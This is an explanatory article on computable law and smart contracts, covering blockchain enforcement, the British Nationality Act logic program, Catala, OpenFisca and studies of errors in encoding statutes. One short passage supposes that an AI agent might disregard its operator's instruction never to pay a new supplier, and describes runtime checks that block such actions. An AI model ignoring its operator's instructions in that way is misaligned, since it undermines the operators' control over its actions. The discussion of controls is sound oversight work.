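# Computable law and smart contracts as constraints on governments, corporations and AI systems

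## What are computable law and smart contracts, and what would make them binding?

Computable law is law, or the terms of a contract, in a form that a computer can apply to facts, such as a program that works out what a household owes in tax. A smart contract also carries out the result, usually by moving money or permissions on a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep and none can alter alone. Research on computable law goes back about half a century, and the term "smart contract" dates from the 1990s. Both offer convenience. Rules in code might also bind a party against its will, such as a government, a company or an AI system, though this is harder to achieve.

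### Before the act or after it

Suppose the speed limit on a road is 50 kilometres an hour. A roadside camera photographs a car doing 65, and some days later the driver gets a fine in the post. The law is enforced after the act, and people can still affect the outcome, because the driver can contest the fine and a court can consider that he was taking his pregnant wife to hospital. Now suppose the car's own software looks up the limit for each road and keeps the car from exceeding it. The driver never breaks the rule, so he has no fine to contest and no chance to explain the emergency to a court.

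*The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth, 2021), a keynote talk by a Stanford computer scientist, imagines something between the two, a dashboard computer that acts like a friendly policeman in the back seat, telling the driver the speed limit and where U-turns are legal. A less friendly version would immediately report each violation to the motor vehicle department and show the driver his mounting fines. The driver could still speed with either version. The hospital trip is also Genesereth's example. He says lawmakers leave such exceptions out of a rule because there may be too many to consider, listing them makes the law unwieldy, and nobody can foresee them all. Courts can consider the missing exceptions case by case after a driver has broken the rule, but a speed limiter stops him from breaking it at all, even when a court would have excused him.

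The limiter works on every driver every time. But it shifts the important decisions to an earlier moment and to the people who compiled the map of speed limits, wrote the software or can change its settings.

### The terms

Computable law covers anything that lets a computer work out how a rule applies. In *Computational Law* (2015), Genesereth included the American tax program TurboTax because it calculates users' tax from the figures they enter and can show which parts of the tax code the answer is based on. He excluded legal databases such as Westlaw, which find documents for a person to read. The rules can be company policies or insurance terms as well as legislation. When a government publishes an executable version of a law alongside the text, this is called "rules as code".

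*A Practical Guide to Smart Contracts and the Law* (Williams, 2023) adopts a definition from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Under that definition, a smart contract is any code that, once a specified condition occurs, is "capable of running automatically according to pre-specified functions". The definition does not mention a blockchain, and a bank's standing order would meet it. Programmers usually use the term more narrowly. *Introduction to smart contracts*, part of the developer documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, defines a smart contract as a program that runs on Ethereum. The narrower sense matters more for binding anyone, because a bank runs its standing orders on its own computers and can stop them.

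A smart contract does not have to be a contract under either definition. The Law Commission's *Smart contracts*, a summary of its work, includes games and online gambling programs among its examples, and such programs need not perform any legal obligation. The Commission therefore uses a separate term, smart legal contract, for a legally binding contract with obligations "defined in and/or performed automatically by a computer program" (quoted in *Smart Contracts*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard). Arya (2021), in *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, describes three forms: an agreement in ordinary language that code performs, an agreement that exists only in code, and a hybrid with some terms in each. The code-only form gives lawyers the most trouble, partly because a program can behave differently from how the parties understood it.

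The categories overlap. TurboTax is computable law but not a smart contract, because it calculates the tax and fills in the forms but leaves the taxpayer to pay. A blockchain game is a smart contract but may have no legal content. A supply agreement written in English, with a payment clause that runs as a program on a blockchain, fits all three categories.

### Szabo, Lessig and Genesereth

According to ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" and set out the idea in texts from 1994 and 1996. He considered the vending machine a primitive ancestor of the smart contract. Anyone with coins can use the machine without a clerk, and the lockbox makes robbing it cost more than the takings are worth. His 1996 essay *Smart Contracts* proposed embedding contracts in every kind of valuable property that people control digitally.

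One of Szabo's examples was a car used as collateral for a loan. If the owner stops paying, the program returns control of the car's keys to the bank, and once the loan is paid off, it permanently removes the bank's access. Szabo recognized that the program would need exceptions, since it should not disable a car doing 75 mph on the freeway. He aimed to make breach expensive for whoever commits it, and prohibitively so where that was worth doing. Making a rule impossible to break is much harder.

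Lessig (2000), approaching the question from constitutional law in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that code, meaning the software and hardware of the internet, regulates conduct as surely as statutes do. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or the content, which made speech hard for any government to control. Other designs could make control easier. On an adults-only website, for example, one kind of digital certificate lets a visitor prove only his age, while another also reveals his name, address and citizenship. The choice between these designs determines how much privacy he has, even though no legislature voted on either.

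Lessig meant this as a warning. People write code and can rewrite it, so he thought it dangerous to rely on code to guarantee freedom. He wanted constitutional values to check what the market builds, just as they check what Congress enacts.

Genesereth was concerned about citizens who cannot find out what the law requires of them. He writes facts and rules as sentences of formal logic and has a computer derive the consequences. Suppose a company forbids managers from sharing an office with their direct subordinates. Given that John manages Ken and both are in office 22, the computer derives that they are officemates and that the arrangement breaks the rule. It can also work backwards from the rule to propose a seating plan that complies.

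Genesereth acknowledged that the method suits building codes and export restrictions better than fields where judges weigh the interests on each side, because it treats the written rule as final. When a rule depends on a vague word, he proposed having a person judge whether the word applies while entering the data, or else not using the method for such rules.

### How a blockchain works

The weakness of a rule stored on someone's own computer is that the owner can change it. An ordinary database has an administrator who can edit any entry, while a blockchain replaces the administrator with a procedure.

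*Technical intro to Ethereum*, another page of the developer documentation, describes the network as a single virtual computer whose state all participants agree on. This shared state consists of every account's balance and every smart contract's code and stored data. Each participating machine, or node, keeps its own copy.

To change the state, a user sends a transaction, which is a request to move some ether (Ethereum's currency) to another account or to run a function of a contract. The user signs it with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key without learning the secret, and the nodes reject a payment from Alice's account that lacks her signature. They identify Alice only by her key, so anyone who steals a copy of it can spend her ether. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) note in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the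 US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a blockchain cannot by itself tie keys to real people, and that one person can hold many keys.

Transactions enter the record in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, participants called validators lock up ether as a stake for the right to propose and check blocks. A validator chosen at random proposes the next block, and other validators check it. Validators earn rewards for honest work and can lose their stake if they cheat. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the previous block, a short string of characters computed from that block's contents that changes if the contents are altered at all. If someone changed a payment from last year, the altered block would no longer match the fingerprint in the following block, so he would have to redo that block and every later one. He would then have to get the network to accept his version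 in place of the one it already holds.

A smart contract's code is part of this record, so it has the same protection. The Ethereum documentation includes a version of Szabo's vending machine written in a couple of dozen lines of code. The program records the account that deploys it as the owner and starts with 100 cupcakes. The "refill" function adds stock and fails unless the owner's account calls it. The "purchase" function moves cupcakes from the machine's balance to the buyer's if the buyer sends at least one ether per cupcake and the machine has enough stock; otherwise it fails.

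All users, including the owner, can do only what these functions permit. No function changes the price, so the minimum stays at one ether. A seller who wants a different minimum has to deploy a second machine at another address and hope that customers use it. No function pays out the takings either, so in this example the ether can never be withdrawn. The cupcakes are only numbers in a table, and the program cannot ensure that anyone bakes them.

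Developers can give a smart contract an upgrade key, a credential that lets its holder change, pause or replace the program. The beginners' guide says a contract's code "cannot be changed once created", which is true of the cupcake machine but not of every contract. The underlying record can sometimes change too. Yaga and colleagues explain that a longer competing chain can replace the newest blocks, so users wait for several more blocks before they rely on a payment. They also describe how, in 2013, a faulty release of Bitcoin's most popular software split the record in two. The developers decided which branch would survive, and this invalidated some users' transactions.

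### What people hope to bind

Today, an official who is legally allowed to spend up to a certain sum can exceed it, and auditors or courts catch this only later, if at all. If a smart contract held the money and had the ceiling in its code, the excess payment would fail. A multisignature contract, which acts only when enough key-holders sign (four out of seven, say), could likewise enforce a rule that no official may spend alone. The hope is to use code to apply constitutional checks to officials, whereas Lessig wanted constitutional checks on code.

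A company that borrows money often gives its lender covenants, which are promises about how it will behave until it has repaid. It might promise not to pay dividends while its debts exceed a set multiple of its earnings. At present, the company can break that promise and argue about it in court. If the covenant were written in code, the code would block the dividend payment or automatically give the lender money that the company had locked up in advance as a bond against a breach.

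The third target is the AI agent, an AI system that chooses and takes actions through tools without a person approving each one. Its operator can tell it never to pay a new supplier, but the agent might not follow the instruction. A runtime check would test each proposed action against coded rules before any tool carried it out, and would block a forbidden payment even if the agent had decided to make it. A blockchain is optional here because the operator, not the agent, is supposed to control the machine that runs the check.

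### Four conditions for binding anyone

Four conditions must hold for a coded rule to bind in any of these cases. The list is a way to organize the evidence, and nobody has established it as a test.

The code has to match what the rule means. Genesereth's stock example of a vague rule is a by-law that reads "No vehicles in the park". An automatic gate that stops anything with wheels could work perfectly and still enforce a different rule from the one the council passed. It would keep out a baby stroller and a van coming to mend the fountain, but let in a horse.

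The facts that reach the code have to be true. By design, smart contracts on Ethereum cannot fetch outside information, because relying on it could keep the nodes from agreeing. They depend on an oracle, which is a person, device or service that reports what has happened elsewhere. Yaga and colleagues give the example of a buyer who pays in cryptocurrency for a physical object. Nothing inside the blockchain can show whether the seller shipped it. If the seller lies or a sensor is broken, the contract will still release the money as written.

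A smart contract binds a party only if that party has no way around the code. A blockchain can enforce its own rules for transactions, but it cannot control what its users do outside it. A contract that caps what an official can spend from one account does not stop him from spending from a second account under another key, or from borrowing through a paper agreement.

The bound party must also be unable to change the code. Suppose a group of banks writes limits on its own lending into a smart contract, on a blockchain that the same banks run. This is a permissioned network, meaning that an owner or consortium decides who may take part. According to Yaga and colleagues, the owner of such a network can replace any number of blocks by legitimate means. The banks could therefore remove the limits whenever they wanted.

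All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on who is trying to break the contract. A vending machine's lock can protect a till full of coins but not a bank vault, and similarly a contract that holds an ordinary borrower may not hold a state. The conditions also conflict. The harder the code is to change, the longer it takes to fix a mistake or add an exception that nobody foresaw. The man driving his wife to hospital needs someone who can switch off the speed limiter, but that person could also switch it off for a getaway driver.

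## How is a law turned into a program?

To turn a law into a program, people rewrite it as conditions and results that a computer can process. The best-known early attempt took place at Imperial College London in July and August 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 logical rules, without help from lawyers. She and her colleagues chose this Act because it consists mostly of definitions, depends little on other legislation and had no case law yet. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they did it and which parts of the Act were hard to translate.

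### The British Nationality Act

Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. The team used Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. In simplified form, section 1(1) becomes:

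```
X is a citizen if
    X's birth took place in the UK on day D, and
    D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
    P is a parent of X, and
    on day D, P was either a citizen or settled in the UK
```

X, D and P are variables, so the same rule applies to everyone. The program works backwards from the question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish the rule's conditions one by one. It uses other rules, such as the Act's definition of "settled", to establish some conditions, and calculates others, such as whether one date is later than another. It asks the user about the rest.

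In the run that Sergot and colleagues printed, the user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. The program then has to determine William's status on that day. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply to him, but another section gave citizenship to people who already held the older citizenship and had the right to live in the UK. The user confirms that William met both conditions on 31 December 1982, and the program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" at any prompt to see which rule requires the answer, and "how" at the end to see the chain of reasoning.

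The team wrote the rules by trial and error, because later sections kept requiring changes to the rules for earlier ones. Under section 50, for example, a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore become a father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth. The team had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on day D" in every rule that mentioned parents.

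Some of the Act's wording was hard to translate into logic. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. This works well for most exceptions, since a person is treated as outside an exception unless the program can prove otherwise. But encoding the foundling rule this way reverses it. Nobody knows the parents, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. It therefore treats the contrary as shown and denies citizenship to the child the section protects. The team rewrote the rule so that the contrary counts as shown only after someone has identified both parents.

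Another provision covers anyone who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". To encode it, the team had to work out what the drafter meant and write a second set of rules for people who died too early, which the drafter had used the phrase to avoid doing. They did not try to define phrases such as "good character". The program assumes that the phrase applies and gives a qualified answer, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

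### Rules with exceptions

Legislators usually state a general rule and add the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Programmers tend to test for the special cases before applying the general rule. A logic program can handle exceptions by adding a condition to the general rule. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) does this for school places, with a rule that a pupil gets a place if he meets a requirement and no exception can be shown.

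The programming language Catala has built-in syntax for exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) developed it with lawyers, drawing on the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky's argument that a logic of ranked defaults suits statutes best. The running example in *Catala* is Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit from selling one's main home. One paragraph caps the exempt profit at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a third withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the previous two years. A Catala programmer works alongside a lawyer, keeping the paragraphs in their legal order and writing the code for each one directly beneath its text, so that the code to update is easy to find when a paragraph changes.

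The core of the language is an expression called a default term:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here c is the ordinary result, j is the condition for it, and each e is an exception. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies, the answer is c when j is true, and the term has no value when j is false. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

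An invented benefit shows the term at work. A household receives 200 a month for each child, less 10% of its monthly income above 2,000, but there is no reduction if a child is disabled. Written as a default and an exception, in a notation close to Catala's, the rule is:

```
reduction = 10% of (income − 2,000), or 0 if income is below 2,000
exception, if a child is disabled:
    reduction = 0
benefit = 200 × number of children − reduction
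```

A household with two children has an income of 2,600. If neither child is disabled, the default applies. The income is 600 above the threshold, so the benefit is reduced by 10% of 600, or 60, from 400 to 340. If one child is disabled, the exception sets the reduction to 0 and the household receives 400.

Writing the code also reveals a case that the English rule leaves out. With an income of 7,000, the reduction is 500, which is more than the 400 it is subtracted from, so the program calculates a benefit of −100. Anyone reading the rule would assume that a benefit stops at zero, but the programmer has to include that limit in the code.

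Merigoux and colleagues had the same problem with the first sentence of Section 121, which requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two years out of the last five. They had to state that a year means 365 days, as a tax regulation provides, and that the period of ownership need not coincide with the period of residence. Months are harder to define than years, because one month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a later version of Catala that lets the programmer specify how to round such dates when the law settles the matter. The compiler can also check whether the choice of rounding affects the result.

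This work is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121. The program for the French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the social security code, came to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. According to *CUTECat* (2024), the Catala compiler translates the finished program into mainstream languages such as C or Python, so an agency can fit it into the software it already has.

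### Taxes and benefits in OpenFisca

OpenFisca, a free Python program, takes a plainer approach suited to whole tax and benefit systems. PolicyEngine, a project that uses an offshoot of OpenFisca for its British and American models, defines the three parts of a country's model. Entities are the people and households that the law applies to. Variables are their properties, such as salary or income tax, and a formula can calculate one variable from others. Parameters are figures, such as tax rates, that apply to everyone and change over time.

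The OpenFisca documentation starts with a flat tax on salary. At a rate of 25%, a salary of 2,000 gives a tax of 500, and the programmer stores this case in a test file so that the computer can repeat the check after every change. The rate goes in a separate file with dates. In OpenFisca's *40 legislation evolutions*, it is 20% from 2015, 25% from 2016 and 30% from 2017. When a legislature raises the rate, the programmer adds a line to this file without changing the formula, and the program can still calculate what somebody owed in an earlier year.

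In such a model, the 200, the 10% and the 2,000 of the invented benefit would all be parameters. An official could raise the 10% to 15% and see the household's payment fall from 340 to 310. Economists do this on a larger scale, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. They run a proposed reform on survey data for a whole population to estimate its cost and who would gain or lose. Mes Aides, a website where people can check which benefits they qualify for, also uses the same French model.

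OpenFisca and Catala treat missing information differently. OpenFisca's *Variables and formulas* explains that the program fills an empty input with a default value, which for a yes-or-no question can be "no". If nobody has recorded whether a child in the household is disabled, and the default is "no", the household would get 340 without a warning that a fact was missing. A Catala program stops when it needs a value that nobody has supplied. A default is convenient for a quick estimate, but in a system that pays people it could cost a family with a disabled child 60 a month.

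*The Legislative Recipe* (2021) observes that the law available as code is mostly legislation that "can be expressed as an arithmetic operation", a phrase from OpenFisca's documentation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that most of the work is still at the pilot stage and confined to prescriptive rules, such as those on benefit eligibility and tax.

### Duties that people can break

A command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, unlike statements such as "Peter is a citizen" or "the benefit is 340". Ordinary logic derives true statements from other true statements, so it is unclear how one command could follow from another. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who raised it in 1937. A program that stores "the tenant pays on the 1st" as a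 fact has a practical version of the problem. If the tenant does not pay, the stored statement is false, but the tenant still has a duty to pay.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is due in situation a. Only a and x are ordinary statements, and the norm itself is neither true nor false. Definitions and permissions can also be written as pairs, each kind in its own list. For example, a definition can pair signing a contract with being an employee, and a permission can pair being an employee with entering the office.

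A few axioms produce new pairs from old ones:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), derive (b, x) whenever b implies a. If car owners must have insurance, so must owners of red cars.
- Conjunction of output: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x and y). If car owners must have insurance and must pay road tax, they must do both.
- Weakening the output: from (a, x), derive (a, y) whenever x implies y. If car owners must have insurance and pay road tax, they must have insurance.

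Chaining duties together takes more care. Suppose you ought to exercise every day, and if you exercise every day, you ought to eat plenty. A simple chaining axiom yields "you ought to eat plenty", which is poor advice if you don't exercise. The repaired axiom derives (a, x and y) from (a, x) and (a and x, y), so the conclusion becomes "you ought to exercise and eat plenty", which keeps the eating tied to the exercise.

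The hardest cases are duties that arise only when somebody breaks another duty. Wiles takes his example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, the latter of the Nationality Act project. A holiday cottage must not have a fence or a dog. If it does have a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Write d for dog, f for fence, w for warning sign and ⊤ for "in any situation", and the two norms are:

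(⊤, not f and not d)

(d, f and w)

Now the owner gets a dog. Strengthening the input turns the first norm into (d, not f and not d), since a rule for every situation covers this one. Conjunction of output then combines it with the second norm, so the owner must both have a fence and not have one. Because a contradiction implies every statement in classical logic, weakening would then give the owner a duty to do anything at all, such as paint the cottage purple.

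A human reader can easily see that the owner is in breach because of the dog, and that he must put up a fence and a sign while the dog stays. To reach the same answer, the logic has to set aside the violated norm before it works out what is due now, while still recording the breach. Wiles's implementation does not include this step. Contracts need it constantly because late fees, repair periods and penalties are all duties that begin with a breach.

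Another view is that a separate logic may be unnecessary. In *The Treatment*, Robert Kowalski, who also helped write the Nationality Act program, proposed handling prohibitions as integrity constraints, which are conditions that a database must always satisfy. A ban on dogs would work like a ban on recording two birthdays for one person. This approach keeps the logic simple and detects violations of the ban, but the duty to build a fence would still need its own rule.

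Full precision also makes the rules hard to write. Wiles gives a formula for a one-sentence rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The formula needs eight variables, and he concedes that no lawyer will ever write such a thing. Language models might write them instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using one to translate legal texts into a version of Catala extended with operators for duties and time. It cites an experiment on French tax law in which GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala 88.8% of the time, but a program can follow the language's grammar and still compute the wrong tax.

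### Where a person has to decide

Suppose the legislature amends the invented benefit so that the reduction disappears when a child is "in serious need" instead of "disabled". The program hardly changes, because the exception still depends on a yes or a no. Now suppose the household with an income of 2,600 has paid for a funeral and fallen three months behind on the rent. The program can calculate that the family gets 400 if a child is in serious need and 340 if not, but it cannot determine which amount applies.

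The programmer could substitute a test, such as rent arrears above 1,000. The program would then decide every case, but it would apply a rule that the legislature never passed. A family with arrears of 990 would lose 60 a month. The word "disabled" was also imprecise, but it seemed precise because a doctor or an agency had already judged each case and recorded the answer in a register. Register data is a large part of why tax and benefits have been the favourite subjects for this kind of work.

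The by-law about vehicles in the park comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called this quality of words open texture. A general word has settled cases and doubtful ones. A car is certainly a vehicle, while a skateboard might be. Better drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but cannot eliminate them, because new things, such as motorized skateboards, will be invented after the law is written. Genesereth notes that politicians also sometimes leave a term ambiguous so that they can reach a compromise. A programmer who then gives the term a precise meaning settles a dispute that the legislature chose to leave to the courts.

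A law leaves a similar gap on purpose when it gives an official discretion. One clause of the Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, read a limit of twelve months as six years if he "thinks fit". Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applies only if the minister has decided to use this power. The second rule correctly captures what follows from his decision but doesn't cover when he should make it.

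Rules can also conflict with each other. *Conditional definitions and exceptions*, a chapter of the Catala language tutorial, uses an invented tax code with a general rate of 20%. Article 3 lowers the rate to 15% for people with two or more children, and Article 4 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. A parent of three who earns $9,000 falls under both articles, and nothing in the text gives either one priority. The program halts and displays the two conflicting lines. The tutorial lets Article 4 prevail because it comes later and is more favorable to the taxpayer. Those are respectable legal reasons, but a person has to weigh them, and a court might weigh them differently in a real tax code.

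Legislative drafters on Jersey's Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) think critics make too much of these gaps. They argue that the objection assumes the program must reach a result without human help. If the aim is to guide a reader through the law, a discretionary term is "just another input point". The program shows the reader the question that somebody has to answer, such as whether a jury finds that the force used was reasonable, and what follows from each answer. The drafters would also rather code a bill before it passes, while they can still fix a clash like the one between Articles 3 and 4.

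This is a good answer for software that gives advice, but the drafters acknowledge that their code captures only what is written in a statute, which is only part of the law. A statute may define an offence without mentioning that young children cannot commit it or that duress is a defence. COHUBICOL, a research project critical of code-driven law, also points out in its review *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that users of the program decide for themselves whether a vague term applies, although only a court or tribunal can decide that with authority.

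That difficulty is serious when a rule is supposed to bind someone. Suppose a ministry runs the child benefit and its own officials judge which children are in serious need. When money is short, they could answer "no" for every family, and the program would pay 340 each time and report no error. The code would hold the ministry to the arithmetic but leave it in control of the exception. The exception would bind the ministry only if someone outside its control gave the answer, or could at least overturn it.

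## How can anyone check that the code says what the law says?

A program that calculates a benefit can be wrong in two ways. It may fail to meet its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, or the specification may misstate the law. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification, and they have done so for some smart contracts. They can't prove in the same way that the specification matches a statute, because the statute is written in English, which isn't precise enough for such a proof.

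The formula for the invented child benefit gave a two-child family with an income of 7,000 a payment of −100. If that formula is the specification, the program meets it exactly, and a proof of its correctness would succeed despite the error. Someone has to find the error by comparing the formula with the law, and in several experiments people did this badly.

### Speeding tickets from 52 programs

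Programmers can turn the same speed limit into code that gives very different results, even though both the limit and a car's speed are numbers. In an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue tickets. According to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

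The programmers had to decide what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends ten minutes above the limit, he could get 600 tickets (one for each reading), a single ticket for the whole stretch, or two if he slowed down briefly in the middle. A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces this choice, because he takes one reading and writes one ticket. The programmers also had to decide whether to forgive small excesses, such as when the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

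Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report from the event where Hartzog and Greg Conti presented the work, describes this as a choice between the letter of the law and its intent. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if the code had a back door for its author.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that some laws rest on an unstated assumption that people will enforce them with leniency and discretion. Red-light cameras, for instance, often allow drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit may follow the words of the statute, but it punishes drivers far more heavily than the police did under it.

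### Three coders and one Copyright Act

The 52 programmers had no legal training, which might explain some of the spread. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues gave a similar task to three legally trained research assistants, who separately encoded the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act. All three already worked on a project that turned legislation into code, and they used its programming language, Turnip. A coder using Turnip first defines basic statements, such as "the work is a computer program", and then connects them with if-then rules.

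In the first week, the coders encoded four copyright exceptions, which let people use a work without permission for purposes such as research, parody or reporting the news. They could not talk to each other. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of basic statements. They then worked separately on three other sections, which cover what copyright protects and what infringes it.

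Witt and colleagues measured how much each pair of coders had in common. They did this once with the files as submitted, and again after they had tidied the names and tenses and repaired rules that could not run. The averages were:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statements, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Shared statements, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Shared rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
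| Shared rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary beforehand probably helped a lot, although three people are a small sample and the sections differed between the weeks. Most of the coders' rules still didn't match. Some coders split the text more finely than others. For the research exception, one coder used a single statement about the purpose being "research or study", while another used eight, which separated research from study and lecturing from teaching.

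These scores compare wording, so they can understate how much coders agree. The rule "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but its wording matches neither of them.

Small differences in form can also change the result. One section gives copyright owners control over the commercial rental of certain recorded works, but not of computer programs. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another granted the right generally and added a stronger rule that removes it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues accept both as valid code. In the logic behind Turnip, however, a condition holds only once someone has established it, so if nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, only the second version gives the owner the right.

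A high score would not prove the coders correct either, because lawyers can share a misreading. Witt and colleagues therefore add a separate step they call legal alignment, in which lawyers check the code against the Act's text, context and purpose and against court decisions. They still don't claim that the result is the law, because Australian courts have the final say on what a statute means.

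### Putting a lawyer beside the programmer

Programmers may misread the law and lawyers may struggle with code, so one possible remedy is to have them work together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 19 computer scientists and six law students. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine had only one or two computer scientists. Each team had up to five hours to turn a short excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that tells debtors whether the excerpt applies to them.

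Bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts. The excerpt lists some that survive it: debts from fraud, child support and similar family payments, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". Courts consider each debt separately, so a debtor with all three kinds needs advice on each.

Only two of the 15 websites gave it, one from the six teams with a law student and one from the nine teams without. Several programmers thought the items on the list depended on each other, and concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One of them said this "doesn't seem right" but that it seemed to follow from the text. Other teams' websites stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so that user might never learn that he could get relief from a student loan.

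The law students generally explained the law correctly, but the programmers did not get all of it. Most of the law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, and these often did not specify what should happen after each answer. In one flowchart, a debtor who reported a fraud debt reached the end without being asked about other debts. Some programmers kept to the written outline even when their partner later asked for a change. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each file of code did and ended up writing instructions that were close to code.

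A separate problem was that none of the teams without a law student recognized that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Most US courts ask whether the debtor could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, whether his situation is likely to last, and whether he has tried in good faith to repay. Six of these teams simply asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two copied a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

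Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them stricter, so that a computer could apply them. Many of the law students replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. Another website asked whether the user would be unable to afford food or water, although judges allow debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

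Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies that have refined tax software for decades, because the participants were students with only a few hours. They consider the conditions closer to those at small non-profits and hackathons. The computer scientists' confidence is still worrying. Fifteen of the 19 would have let court clerks use their website to decide real cases, while none of the six law students would. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused.

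### Language models as translators

A language model is trained on both statutes and code, so it might avoid the misunderstandings between lawyers and programmers. In January 2024, Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into code based on input/output logic. He accepted all four translations, one after two rounds of corrections. While preparing his 2026 paper, he found that three of the four ran without errors but encoded the wrong rule.

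One rule said that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. GPT-4's code returned "true" for everyone, including Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond. Wiles did not notice the mistake because "true" was the right answer in three of the four test cases. Another rule required a secretary to write down whatever her manager has to do. GPT-4 wrote beside one test that Laura should have no duty because Dave was not a manager, but its code never checked who was a manager and gave her the duty anyway.

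The third faulty translation was of a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured the distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would have reported a breach by a satellite passing 400 kilometres directly above the station.

Wiles's test provides very little evidence, because he tried four sentences in one conversation, judged the results himself and used a model that is now more than two and a half years old. He expects newer models to translate better. Models and people both make translation errors, and the type of error matters more than the rate. A call to a function that does not exist crashes the program, so somebody fixes it, but a program that imposes a duty on the wrong person runs without any warning.

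Tests of later models have been larger, but they measure other things. The experiment with GPT-4.1 on French tax law counted how often the output followed Catala's grammar. In *An End-to-End Agentic Pipeline for Smart Contract Translation and Quality Evaluation* (Goel, Shah and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote smart contracts from 9,000 plain-language descriptions, then audited each contract for security flaws and could revise it twice. The researchers scored the results and compared them with contracts that experts had written from the same descriptions. The largest part of the score, 35%, depends on whether the contract follows the obligations, deadlines and financial terms in the description.

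That test is closer to the right question, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and most statutes have no expert encoding to check a model's output against. A good score on contract descriptions also doesn't show that a newer model would encode benefit rules correctly. Testing models on benefit rules is more direct, and the Policy2Code challenge, listed in Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, invited people to try generative AI on US benefit rules.

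### Ways to catch the mistakes

Pairing a lawyer with a programmer catches misreadings of the law, provided that the lawyer can follow the code. Laying out the code like the statute can help. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for French taxes whose programs aim to follow the tax code clause by clause, much as Catala programs do. A lawyer can then check which words of the statute each line comes from. Such a check could have exposed a problem that Escher and colleagues mention in a Colorado benefits system, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the rules.

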